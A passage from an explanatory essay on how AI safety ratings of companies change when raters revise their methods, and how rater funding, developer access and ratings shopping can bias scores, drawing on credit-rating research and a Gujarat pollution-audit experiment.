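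SaferAI has since kept its criteria fixed and compared successive frameworks from the same company. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. SaferAI lowered xAI's marks on the affected criteria. It did the same when Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". These reductions can be traced to sentences the companies rewrote.

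Even with fixed criteria, a score can change because a rater reads the same text differently. *Indicator Risk Identification* (July 2025), a Future of Life Institute score sheet based on SaferAI's criteria, gave Meta 33 percent for identifying risks. SaferAI later published a score of 23 percent. SaferAI names only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the assessment, so Meta's lower score probably came from SaferAI's checks for consistency between companies.

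### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

The Future of Life Institute changed its method much less between its winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. It added two indicators, both in the Current Harms domain. The table compares each company's overall score and Current Harms grade in the two editions.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | C+ to B- |
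| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | C- to C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | C to C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | D+ to D- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | D to C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | D+ to C- |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | F to F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | D+ to D- |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, which put it below the 2.3 needed for a C+ and lowered its grade to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far but stayed 0.01 above the cutoff for a C, so it kept that grade. The summer scorecard shows a downward arrow for OpenAI and none for Google DeepMind.

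A change of 0.03 is too small to interpret. With three reviewers per domain, two grades of B- instead of B would account for all of it. Two reviewers also left the panel between editions and one joined, and outsiders can't check whether the new reviewer graded more harshly.

A company's letter grade depends on the rounding rule as much as on the score. The Future of Life Institute gives a company the highest letter whose value its score has reached. If it chose the nearest letter, OpenAI would have kept its C+ and Anthropic would have had a B- in both editions. The institute's web page describes a scale with whole letters only, and on that scale OpenAI would have had a C both times.

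Different scores can also receive the same letter grade. OpenAI received a D+ for a score of 1.32 in the first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and a C for 2.10 in *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Its latest grade is again a C, but its score is 0.18 higher than in summer 2025.

Ranks have a similar weakness. The institute reports that Meta improved from sixth place to fourth. Meta's score did rise, but Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the scores of the companies just above it fell.

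One remedy is to change a letter grade only when the score passes the boundary by some margin, such as 0.05. OpenAI would then have kept its C+. But a new company that scored 2.28 in the same edition would get a C, and the institute would have trouble explaining why identical scores received different grades. It is simpler to print the number beside the letter, as the institute already does, and to show an arrow only when the number has moved by more than reviewers ordinarily disagree.

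### What the domain grades reveal

The institute's domain grades make it possible to roughly separate changes in method from changes in conduct, because the indicators changed in only one of the six domains, Current Harms. xAI got an F in that domain both times. An F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, so xAI's domain score can have fallen by at most 0.7, which would lower its overall score by about 0.12. Its overall score fell by 0.52, so at least 0.40 of the drop came from the domains with unchanged indicators.

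This doesn't mean that all of the 0.40 came from a change in xAI's safety practices. xAI didn't return the survey, which left reviewers with less information, and survey participation is itself an indicator. But the two new indicators were not the main cause of the 0.40.

Meta's overall score rose even though its Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D-, which took between 0.05 and 0.17 off the overall score. The other five domains must therefore have added between 0.27 and 0.39. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding, which is the kind of evidence the new incidents indicator adds. The change of method probably lowered Meta's overall grade, while changes in its practices raised it.

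OpenAI's grade rose in Current Harms, the domain with the new indicators, so the other five domains together must have fallen by between 0.03 and 0.13. The new indicators may still have kept the Current Harms grade from rising further.

The institute could easily replace these ranges with exact figures by asking the reviewers who grade Current Harms to give each company two grades, one that uses all nine indicators and one that leaves out the two new ones.

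### Scoring the same evidence twice

Those double grades would be a small example of parallel scoring, which means scoring the same evidence under the old and new methods and publishing both results. Suppose a lab scores 60 in year one, then 40 in year two after the rater revises its method. The rater also scores the year-two evidence under the old method and gets 54.

The lab's score fell 20 points, from 60 under the old method to 40 under the new one. Under the old method, the year-two evidence gives a score of 54, so 6 points of the fall come from the lab's conduct and 14 from the revision.

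The rater may also be able to rescore the year-one evidence under the new method. Suppose it scores 48. Under the new method the lab fell from 48 to 40, so 8 points of the drop come from its conduct. The other 12 points come from the revision, because the same year-one evidence scores 60 under the old method and 48 under the new one.

Both splits add up to 20, and neither contains a mistake. They differ because the two methods give different weight to the things that got worse. The four scores could come from a rating with only two parts, written policies and test results. Say that policies count for 80 percent under the old method and 40 percent under the new one:

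| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policies | 66 | 61 | −5 |
| Test results | 36 | 26 | −10 |
| Old method (80% policies, 20% tests) | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| New method (40% policies, 60% tests) | 48 | 40 | −8 |

The lab's test score fell twice as much as its policy score. The new method gives tests three times their former weight, so it produces a larger overall decline from the same conduct. If both scores had fallen equally, it would not have mattered whether the change of method or the change of conduct was counted first.

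A rater usually has a reason to prefer one order. It revises its method because it believes the new one is more accurate, so the new method should also give the better estimate of how much the lab's conduct changed. In this example, the rater should attribute 8 points to conduct and 12 to method. The 12 points are the amount by which the old method overrated the lab in year one. A rater with no reason to prefer either order can average the two and attribute 7 points to conduct and 13 to method.

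A rater can't always give the preferred split, because it requires year-one evidence that the rater may not have collected. If the rater adds a survey question this year, for example, it has no answers from last year. It can still score this year's evidence under the old method and report 6 and 14, as long as it says which comparison it made. It should use the same split for every company.

A revision with several parts can be divided further. Stanford's team changed the indicators and also compiled some reports that companies had previously written themselves. To separate the effects of these two changes, it could score Mistral's 2025 evidence on the old indicators, then count how many of the lost points depended on information that Mistral had supplied only in its 2024 report. The three causes (conduct, indicators and evidence) can be separated in six different orders, which can give up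 to six different answers, so a rater should choose the order before seeing the results.

Random error limits how precisely a rater can separate the effect of a revised method from the effect of changed conduct. If each score is typically off by 3 points and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores is typically off by about 4. The rater in the example could then say that the revision mattered more than conduct, but not whether conduct accounted for 6 points or 8. The same reviewers should score a given body of evidence under both methods, because the error from a misread fact will then affect both scores and partly cancel out when they are compared.

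Parallel scoring also shows when a revision changes the order of companies. Suppose a second lab has 50 for policies and 50 for tests in year two, so it scores 50 under either method. The first lab leads it by 54 to 50 under the old method and trails by 40 to 50 under the new one. If the rater publishes only the new ranking, the second lab will seem to have improved and overtaken the first.

### Keeping some indicators fixed

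Parallel scoring adds work. Stanford's team would have had to make 900 extra judgments to apply its 100 old indicators to the 2025 evidence for the nine companies it scored in both years. A rater that can't take on that much extra work can keep a core of indicators fixed, revise the rest, and publish a separate score for the core. Readers can then use the full score as the best current estimate and the core score to follow the trend.

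A rater that sets no fixed weights, like the Future of Life Institute, has to grade the core separately. This is because a reviewer struck by the new evidence on military work may give less weight to watermarking and privacy than before, even though those indicators are still included.

Even the core goes out of date, so the rater must replace parts of it. The rater can do this gradually, keeping most of the core the same from one edition to the next, and add up the score changes between editions. But the errors also accumulate. If each comparison is typically off by 3 points and the errors are independent, the total change over four comparisons is typically off by 6.

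### Matching old indicators to new ones

When a rater rewrites most of its indicators, as Stanford's team did, it can publish a map from the old ones to the new. Wan and colleagues describe many of the changes in enough detail to show how such a map would work:

| What happened to the indicator | Example from the 2025 revision | What readers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Products of its own in which the company uses the model | Old and new results directly |
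| Split | Sources of training data became separate indicators on languages and subject areas | Clear cases, where a company meets both new indicators or neither |
| Merged | Risks, limitations and trustworthiness became one group | The new result with the old ones combined |
| Made stricter | A description of risks became a taxonomy of risks | Passes only, since a failure might have passed before |
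| Added | Seven indicators on monitoring after release | Nothing |
| Dropped | Justification and appeals when a company enforces its usage policy | Nothing |

The map also shows that there may be little left to compare. The index has seven groups of downstream indicators, which concern how people use a model and with what effects. Four of these groups contain 23 indicators in total, only three of which come from the earlier editions. By contrast, the 12 indicators on computing resources and training methods are largely unchanged.

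### Linking scores statistically

Exam boards face this problem every year, because they must write new questions and still keep results comparable. They often reuse some questions from an earlier exam. If this year's candidates do as well on the reused questions as the earlier candidates did, but worse on the rest, the new questions were probably harder, and the board adjusts the results.

A safety rater can do something similar. Suppose 20 of its 100 indicators stay the same, and the companies' average falls from 60 percent to 52 on those 20 and from 60 to 40 on the whole rating. If the shared indicators are typical of the rest, conduct explains about 8 points of the overall fall and the revision about 12.

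The indicators that two versions of a rating share are often not typical of the whole set. Stanford's 12 shared indicators, on computing and training methods, cover some of the subjects on which companies disclose least. A company that stops publishing its energy use may still have improved its whistleblower policy, and a comparison of versions based on those 12 indicators would not show that improvement.

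Exam boards also have thousands of candidates, while Stanford had nine companies. Those companies' scores fell by about 6 points on average, but subtracting 6 points from each 2024 score would miss four of the nine 2025 scores by more than 20 points. With so few companies, a rater can use linking to estimate how the group as a whole changed, but not to convert any one company's score.

Linking works better for tests of models than for ratings of companies, because a company can't be kept unchanged the way a model can. If Gray Swan revised its cheating benchmark, it could run both versions on a few older models, and any consistent difference would have to come from the benchmark. Suppose those models cheat in 10 percent of runs on the old version and 16 percent on the new one. A new model that cheats in 16 percent of runs on the new version is then probably no worse than they are, even though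 its rate is higher than theirs was on the old version. Models with downloadable weights are the safest reference points, because developers sometimes update the models they host without changing the names.

### Labeling versions

Every score should include the version of the method that produced it, such as "54 (version 1)" or "40 (version 2)". The label should be part of the score in tables, charts and data files, because journalists copy numbers without their footnotes. SaferAI's change from a five-point scale to percentages was an accidental sign that the method had changed, but Semafor still reported the two ratings as the same analysis.

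A chart should show scores from the old and new methods as separate lines. If the rater has scored one edition with both methods, both lines cover that year, and the gap between them is the effect of the revision. Stanford's team could still draw such a chart for the nine companies by scoring their 2025 evidence on the 2024 indicators.

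## Deciding who pays the rater

Investors paid for credit ratings from 1909, when John Moody established the arrangement, until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging issuers, according to a history from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974. A common explanation is free-riding, since subscribers could pass a rating on to people who hadn't paid for it. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) concludes that payment by investors is efficient if raters can overcome this problem, and leads to underprovision if they can't.

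Under issuer-pays, a stricter method lowers the ratings of the rater's own customers, and a more generous one raises them. Managers can inflate ratings without ordering analysts to do so, by funding and approving the welcome changes sooner than the unwelcome ones. Suppose each year brings evidence for one change that should raise scores by 5 points and another that should lower them by 5. If the rater takes one year to adopt each increase and three years to adopt each decrease, it will always be missing one increase and three decreases, so its scores will be 10 points too high even though every change it made was correct.

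Credit agencies have treated stricter and more generous methods very differently. In 2006 S&P applied its stricter mortgage model to new deals and left the old ratings alone. In April 2010 Moody's and Fitch moved US municipal bonds, which states and cities issue, onto the more generous scale they used for companies. More than half a million bonds got better ratings, as Beatty, Gillette and colleagues (2019) describe in *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* Moody's alone raised its ratings on $1.3 trillion of debt by one to three notches. It told users that the change "does not reflect an improvement in credit quality".

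S&P said it had always used a single scale and made no such change, so the researchers could use it for comparison. Texas and California disclose what municipal issuers pay for ratings, and those records show that Moody's and Fitch earned higher fees after the change. Both agencies also gained market share.

This doesn't prove that the agencies acted for the money. They had a good reason for the revision, since they wanted a rating to mean the same thing for a city as for a company. Converting a scale is also much easier than rerunning thousands of mortgage pools. But the fees would have risen whether or not the revision was justified, and no agency could expect a similar reward for a revision that lowered ratings.

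### What changed when issuers paid

S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 allows an unusually clean test, because Moody's was already charging them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until July 1974, when S&P began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose to the same level. A change in the economy can't easily explain this, since it would have affected both agencies' ratings.

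S&P raised its ratings by an average of about 20 percent of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. The increase lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of about $51 million. S&P raised ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

The comparison can't show which ratings were more accurate, because S&P's earlier ratings might have been too low. Companies may also have shared more information once they were customers. But better information should have affected the other bonds too, so fees are the more likely explanation.

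*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a small agency that charges subscribers. Moody's ratings were steadier but slower to identify companies at risk of default, and Rapid Ratings ranked companies' risk more accurately. Moody's still lagged after the researchers adjusted for its policy of keeping ratings stable, so that policy doesn't fully explain the delay. However, the agencies differ in more than who pays them, and two agencies are a small sample.

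The other study, *Rating Agency Fees*, examined municipal bonds and took account of how hard each one was to analyze. Agencies were more likely to downgrade bonds later if their ratings had been unexpectedly expensive, and to upgrade them if their ratings had been cheap. Issuers who paid more therefore seem to have initially received ratings that were too high.

### A model of careless rating

Ratings can be inflated even when the rater is honest. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) models a rater that never lies but may not work hard enough. A company wants investors to fund a project that is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The rater studies the project and reaches the right answer with probability 1/2 + e, where e is its effort and ranges from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 1/2 (always right).

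Suppose 30 of 100 projects are good. A diligent rater with e = 0.3 is right 80 percent of the time, so it gives high ratings to 24 good projects and 14 bad ones. A careless rater with e = 0.1 is right 60 percent of the time, so it gives high ratings to 18 good projects and 28 bad ones. The careless rater gives more high ratings (46 against 38), and most of them are wrong. If most projects were good, a careless rater would instead give too few high ratings.

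Rating well takes effort that customers can't see, so they have to reward the rater for results. In the best contract, the rater earns nothing when a project it rated highly fails. Real agencies collect their fees in advance, but a similar incentive exists if a good record brings them more business later.

Ratings in the model are less accurate when the company orders them than when investors do. The company wants some accuracy, because investors would ignore a worthless rating, but a more accurate rating requires a higher fee, which reduces the company's profit. Investors, however, order ratings even when the information isn't worth the cost. Either arrangement can therefore be better overall, depending on how promising the project looked before it was rated.

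The model also explains why a rater might be slow to admit mistakes. If it must rate the project twice, customers can encourage a careful first rating by paying the second fee only if the first rating proves right. But then a rater that has made a mistake has no reason to work on the correction. Paying it well for the correction would give it a reason, but it would then lose less by making the mistake. The best compromise is a low fee after a mistake, which leads the rater to put too little effort into the correction. This problem doesn't depend on issuers paying, so a rater with no commercial clients could have it too.

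Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to AI. The first is that customers eventually learn whether the project succeeded, but nobody can yet check a grade for existential safety against outcomes. The second is that the company knows no more about its project than anyone else does, but AI developers know far more about their systems than outside raters do. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh also left out ratings shopping.

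### The case for letting issuers pay

*Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel 2020), a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the current system, in which issuers pay for ratings and agencies can therefore publish them free. Fund managers use the ratings to judge bonds, and households and regulators use them to judge the fund managers. Judging the managers matters because US households and nonprofits directly own less than 7 percent of corporate bonds and hold most of the rest through funds and insurers. Public ratings also let journalists and academics find mistakes, and agencies know that investigators will examine their decisions after the next crisis.

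As evidence, Mandel correctly notes that even among the mortgage securities and CDOs rated in 2006, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years. But this tests only the ranking. AAA-rated CDOs still defaulted far more often than S&P had predicted, so the correct ranking would have been little help to an investor who relied on the AAA rating.

Mandel is more persuasive about the alternative, which is to have subscribers pay. Investors about to buy a bond gain from a low rating, because the bond will then pay more interest. Once they own it, they want the agency to be slow to downgrade. Fund managers opposed faster ratings when Moody's proposed them in 2002. A rater paid by subscribers would therefore also face pressure to delay a stricter method.

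In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), Tang, Peytcheva and Li gave graduate business students the output of a rating model and asked them to rate two companies. The students gave higher ratings when told that an important client had bet on the company's success, and lower ratings when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to notice. Students are not professional analysts, but professional analysts can also learn their clients' positions. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, for falsely stating that it didn't know its subscribers' positions. On at least three occasions, its founder and main analyst had learned whether a client was betting for or against a security.

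Removing the issuer's money may not be enough either. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) examines subprime mortgage bonds after the market for new ones collapsed. Banks issued $509 billion of them in 2006 and almost none after 2007, so S&P had no new subprime fees to protect. In April 2008, UBS analysts predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds in a widely watched group would lose principal, a forecast that was, if anything, too optimistic. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA.

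Lucas, who worked on the UBS forecasts, concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill after decades of not needing it. That may be part of the explanation, but S&P also had reasons not to admit how wrong it had been, and the same banks paid it for other ratings. The episode shows that ending a conflict of interest doesn't supply the staff or knowledge needed for a better method.

A newer defense of having the rated company pay comes from *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026), which models a rater that can observe both a company's underlying prospects and its managers' effort. If investors pay, the rater concentrates on prospects, because that information helps investors trade. If the company pays, the rating also reflects effort, which gives managers more reason to work hard. A safety rating should encourage effort too, so this is a fair argument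 for letting developers pay. But the incentive in the model comes from the rating's effect on the price at which insiders sell their shares, so the argument applies only if AI safety grades have a similar effect.

### What AI evaluators depend on

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund AI evaluators, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, so they know these arrangements well and have an interest in them. The organizations are small. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK government's AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

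Philanthropic funding removes the developer's power to withhold a fee, but donors have opinions about which risks matter. A foundation worried mainly about loss of control may pay for a new indicator on containment but not for one on children's safety. A donor may also own shares in a developer. A rater whose grant runs out next year may put off an expensive revision. Raters can reduce these problems by publishing their donors' interests in AI companies and by seeking grants that last longer than the interval between revisions.

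Even an evaluator that takes no money may depend on a developer for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms. Evaluators who want to see the next model may soften a finding about the current one. They may also hesitate to add a test they expect the developer to fail.

Developers' recent agreements give evaluators more freedom, but not complete freedom. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't block METR's reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's four embedded assessors also publish independently, each within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove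 confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Comparing METR's staff to bank examiners overstates the staff's independence. Examiners work for the government and a bank can't make them leave, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them.

Redactions and delays also affect raters who have no part in these agreements. Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers a kind of failure that no rating covers. If the developer removes the details, other raters will know that their methods have a gap but not which test to add. A one-month delay could make the finding miss the cutoff for a rating that appears twice a year, which would keep it out for another six months. Evaluators could at least report how many passages a developer removed and how long it delayed each report.

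### Verifiers that developers would hire

Several US proposals would create a market in safety certificates. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers against safety standards. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and can't update rules quickly enough, while competing private verifiers could keep their standards current. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes four efforts:

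| Place | What the proposal does | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers retain licensed IVOs, which would audit them and report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Connecticut | The state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates help a company in court without fully protecting it | Pilot enacted in spring 2026 |
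| California | SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Virginia | A state commission will study IVOs | Study ordered |

Developers would typically choose and pay the IVO under these schemes. That may make an IVO more reluctant to tighten its method than a credit agency is, for two reasons. First, it would have very few possible customers. If an IVO earns the same fee from each of eight developers and a stricter test drives away two, it loses a quarter of its revenue. Second, a certificate is either granted or refused, and in Connecticut a developer that was refused one would lose an advantage in court. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite evidence from Cornaggia and Cornaggia that Moody's inflated ratings mainly at a similar threshold, the bottom of investment grade, where a lower rating would have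 stopped regulated investors from buying.

Licensing is the main safeguard, because the government can withdraw an IVO's license for poor work. An Indian state has tried something similar with pollution auditors.

### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed qualified members and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

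The audits were still nearly worthless. Plants could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently hadn't taken all the measurements. The auditors with the best reputations told researchers that they had cut back or closed their audit businesses because honest work didn't pay, according to a project report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

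The same researchers worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a package of four changes, which they applied to about half the plants, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
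- Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the auditors' visits without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third 35,000.

The engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. In that system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. The new system reduced false passes by 80 percent. For particulates, a form of air pollution, 73 percent of the old system's readings fell just below the legal limit, compared with only 19 percent of the engineers' readings.

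Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of the work and not just from hiring better people. Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties. In a separate part of the project, the researchers raised government inspections from about two a year to about four and found no significant reduction in pollution.

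This is much stronger evidence than any comparison of rating agencies, because the researchers randomly assigned plants to the new system. But they tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though they have some nonexperimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. And Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, whereas a developer with a bad safety grade faces little more than embarrassment.

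The largest difference is that an engineer can measure the true level of pollution. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to design AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Repeat checks can catch an evaluator who misreports a cheating rate or overlooks a published policy, but they can't show that everyone is using the wrong test, as the agencies were with mortgages. The experiment also didn't change the pollution standard, so its lesson for a method revision is indirect: auditors who don't depend on the plants they audit have less reason to resist a stricter standard.

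### Comparing the alternatives

Credit regulators have discussed other payment systems for years without trying them. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, listed seven in GAO's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012) and found that nobody had put any of them into practice. AI has fewer established interests to overcome, and the options differ in how they would affect a stricter method:

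| Who pays | Why a stricter method might pass | What could still block it |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Developers have no fee to withhold | Donors' priorities, or grants that end |
| Insurers | An outdated method leads to unexpected claims | Losses larger than the policy covers |
| All developers, through a levy | Each pays the same whatever its score | Whoever controls the fund |
| Developers, through a clearinghouse that assigns evaluators | Developers can't pick a lenient evaluator | Developers that leave the scheme |

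Insurers have the best reason to want accuracy, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk and lose customers if they overestimate it. AI Frontiers therefore favors compulsory liability insurance over IVOs. This is a good argument for common harms, but it is weak for catastrophes. If a policy covers $1 billion and an accident costs $100 billion, the insurer bears 1 percent of the loss and has little reason to study losses above the policy limit. Insurers also lack past claims to learn from, and they may keep their assessments private. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks altogether.

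A levy could be small. Developers with a combined revenue of £66 billion would pay 0.1 percent of it to match AISI's £66 million a year. Deciding who spends the money is harder. An industry body could cut funding to an evaluator whose new method embarrassed its members, and a government might protect a developer whose models its army uses. Mandel similarly worries that credit rating agencies chosen by a government would hesitate to downgrade its debt.

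*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes the system closest to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and collect fees from developers. But membership would be voluntary, so developers with the most to hide could stay out, and a member that disliked a stricter method could leave and stop paying fees. If Congress won't make membership compulsory, developers should at least have to commit for several years, so that they can't leave over a single revision.

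Mandel objects that random assignment would make raters lazy, because they would get work however well they did it. Gujarat addressed this by checking a sample of the work and paying for accuracy. An AI clearinghouse could do the same wherever a second evaluator can repeat the work. The Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators for nine companies produce 333 entries, so checking 20 percent would mean repeating about 67. If an evaluator had biased ten entries in a developer's favor, the chance of catching at least one would be about 89 percent, assuming the second evaluator recognized any biased entry they checked.

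The clearinghouse should also pay separately for reviewing old scores, preferably with different people doing the work. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model shows why a rater puts too little effort into correcting its own mistakes. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of a credit rating agency, where the surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. In that study, disagreements between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Raters that rely on grants can also budget for reviews, since a grant that covers only the next edition leaves no money to find out how wrong the last one was.

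## Letting developers choose among raters

A company that decides which of its ratings people see can mislead the public even when its raters are honest and well funded. In ratings shopping, raters apply their methods honestly but disagree, and the company publishes the most favorable result. In catering, a rater loosens or overrides its method to win the company's business.

Either practice can undo a method revision. Suppose three raters would give a developer 60, 58 and 52 out of 100, and the developer publishes only the 60. If the most generous rater then adopts a stricter method and lowers its score to 45, the developer can publish the 58 instead. The revision lowers that rater's score by 15 points but the published score by only 2. The rater also loses a customer, which gives the other two a reason not to adopt stricter methods themselves.

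### How shopping inflates honest ratings

Suppose each rater's score equals the truth plus an independent error, and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The better of two scores is their average plus half the gap between them. The average has no bias, so the expected overstatement is half the expected gap. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of s√2, and the average size of a normal variable centered on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The overstatement is therefore:

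½ × √(2/π) × s√2 = s/√π ≈ 0.56s

It grows as the company consults more raters. The last column assumes a true score of 50 and errors of typically 10 points.

| Raters consulted | Average overstatement | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 55.6 |
| 3 | 0.85s | 58.5 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 65.4 |

No rater in this example lied or lowered a standard. Readers who knew the company had consulted three raters could subtract 8.5 points and be right on average. For the same reason, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) note in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that shopping would be harmless if issuers had to disclose every rating they requested. Before the US financial reforms of 2010, a bank that disliked a CDO rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden.

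A company gains less from choosing among raters that make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the higher of two scores overstates the truth by about 0.4s. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI share evidence on safety frameworks, so a developer probably gains less by choosing between them on that subject.

Issuers gain more from shopping for ratings when a product is hard to rate, and AI developers are at least as hard to rate as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) were. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) summarizes a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which raters report honestly, but some investors don't allow for the issuer choosing which rating to show them. Noisier ratings give the issuer more room to exploit those investors. If raters are typically off by 3 points on a simple bond, the best of three scores will be about 2.5 points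 too high on average. If they are off by 15 points on a complicated CDO, it will be about 13 points too high.

### When inflating a rating pays

Bolton and colleagues built a model in which raters can also lie. Half of all investments are good and never default, and the other half default with probability p. A rater's analysis identifies the type correctly with probability e. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, and pays the fee F only if it does. If an investment with a high rating later defaults, the damage to the rater's reputation costs the rater R.

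When the analysis indicates a bad investment, that investment really is bad with probability e and defaults with probability e × p. An honest rater would report this and earn nothing. A dishonest one comes out ahead if

F > e × p × R

Suppose the rater is right 80 percent of the time, bad investments default 20 percent of the time, the fee is $500,000 and a damaged reputation costs $2 million. The expected cost of lying is 0.8 × 0.2 × $2 million = $320,000, which is less than the fee, so the rater would lie. If bad investments defaulted 40 percent of the time, the expected cost would be $640,000 and the rater would be honest. Raters are therefore more tempted to inflate ratings in a boom, when few investments fail.

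It also depends on investors who take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage pension money and their pay hardly depends on results. Sophisticated investors recognize an inflated rating and pay only what the investment is worth. The more trusting investors there are, the more an issuer will pay for a high rating.

Bolton and colleagues found that, over a wide range of conditions, a market with two raters works worse than a market with one. Two ratings could give investors more information, but the issuer can buy only the better one. They also studied a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main agencies, under which issuers would pay before seeing the rating. In the model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings but doesn't stop issuers from shopping for the best one. Preventing that would also require them to disclose every rating. A rater that has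 already collected its fee may put less work into its method.

If developers paid a rater for existential safety grades, concern for its reputation would do little to stop it from grading too generously, because nobody can yet check those grades against outcomes.

### Testing the two explanations

Shopping and catering lead to different predictions about securities with two AAA ratings. If issuers shop among honest agencies, a security that two agencies rated AAA should do better than one with a single rating. If agencies cater to issuers by matching each other's ratings to win business, the second AAA is little further evidence of quality.

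The evidence on ratings shopping conflicts. In *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz found that agencies downgraded structured finance slices more often when they had only one rating, which is consistent with shopping. But more than 80 percent of the slices had two or three ratings, so shopping can't easily explain most of the failures. Griffin and colleagues examined 2,790 CDOs and found instead that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than those rated by only one of them. Benmelech and Dlugosz's data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, and covered a broader set of securities, which may explain the difference.

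Griffin and colleagues then looked at 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. The two agencies' estimates of default risk for the same deal differed by 30 percent on average, and their correlation assumptions by 57 percent. When the researchers put both sets of assumptions through a common model, the resulting AAA slices differed in size by about 10 percent, yet the agencies usually approved AAA slices of identical size.

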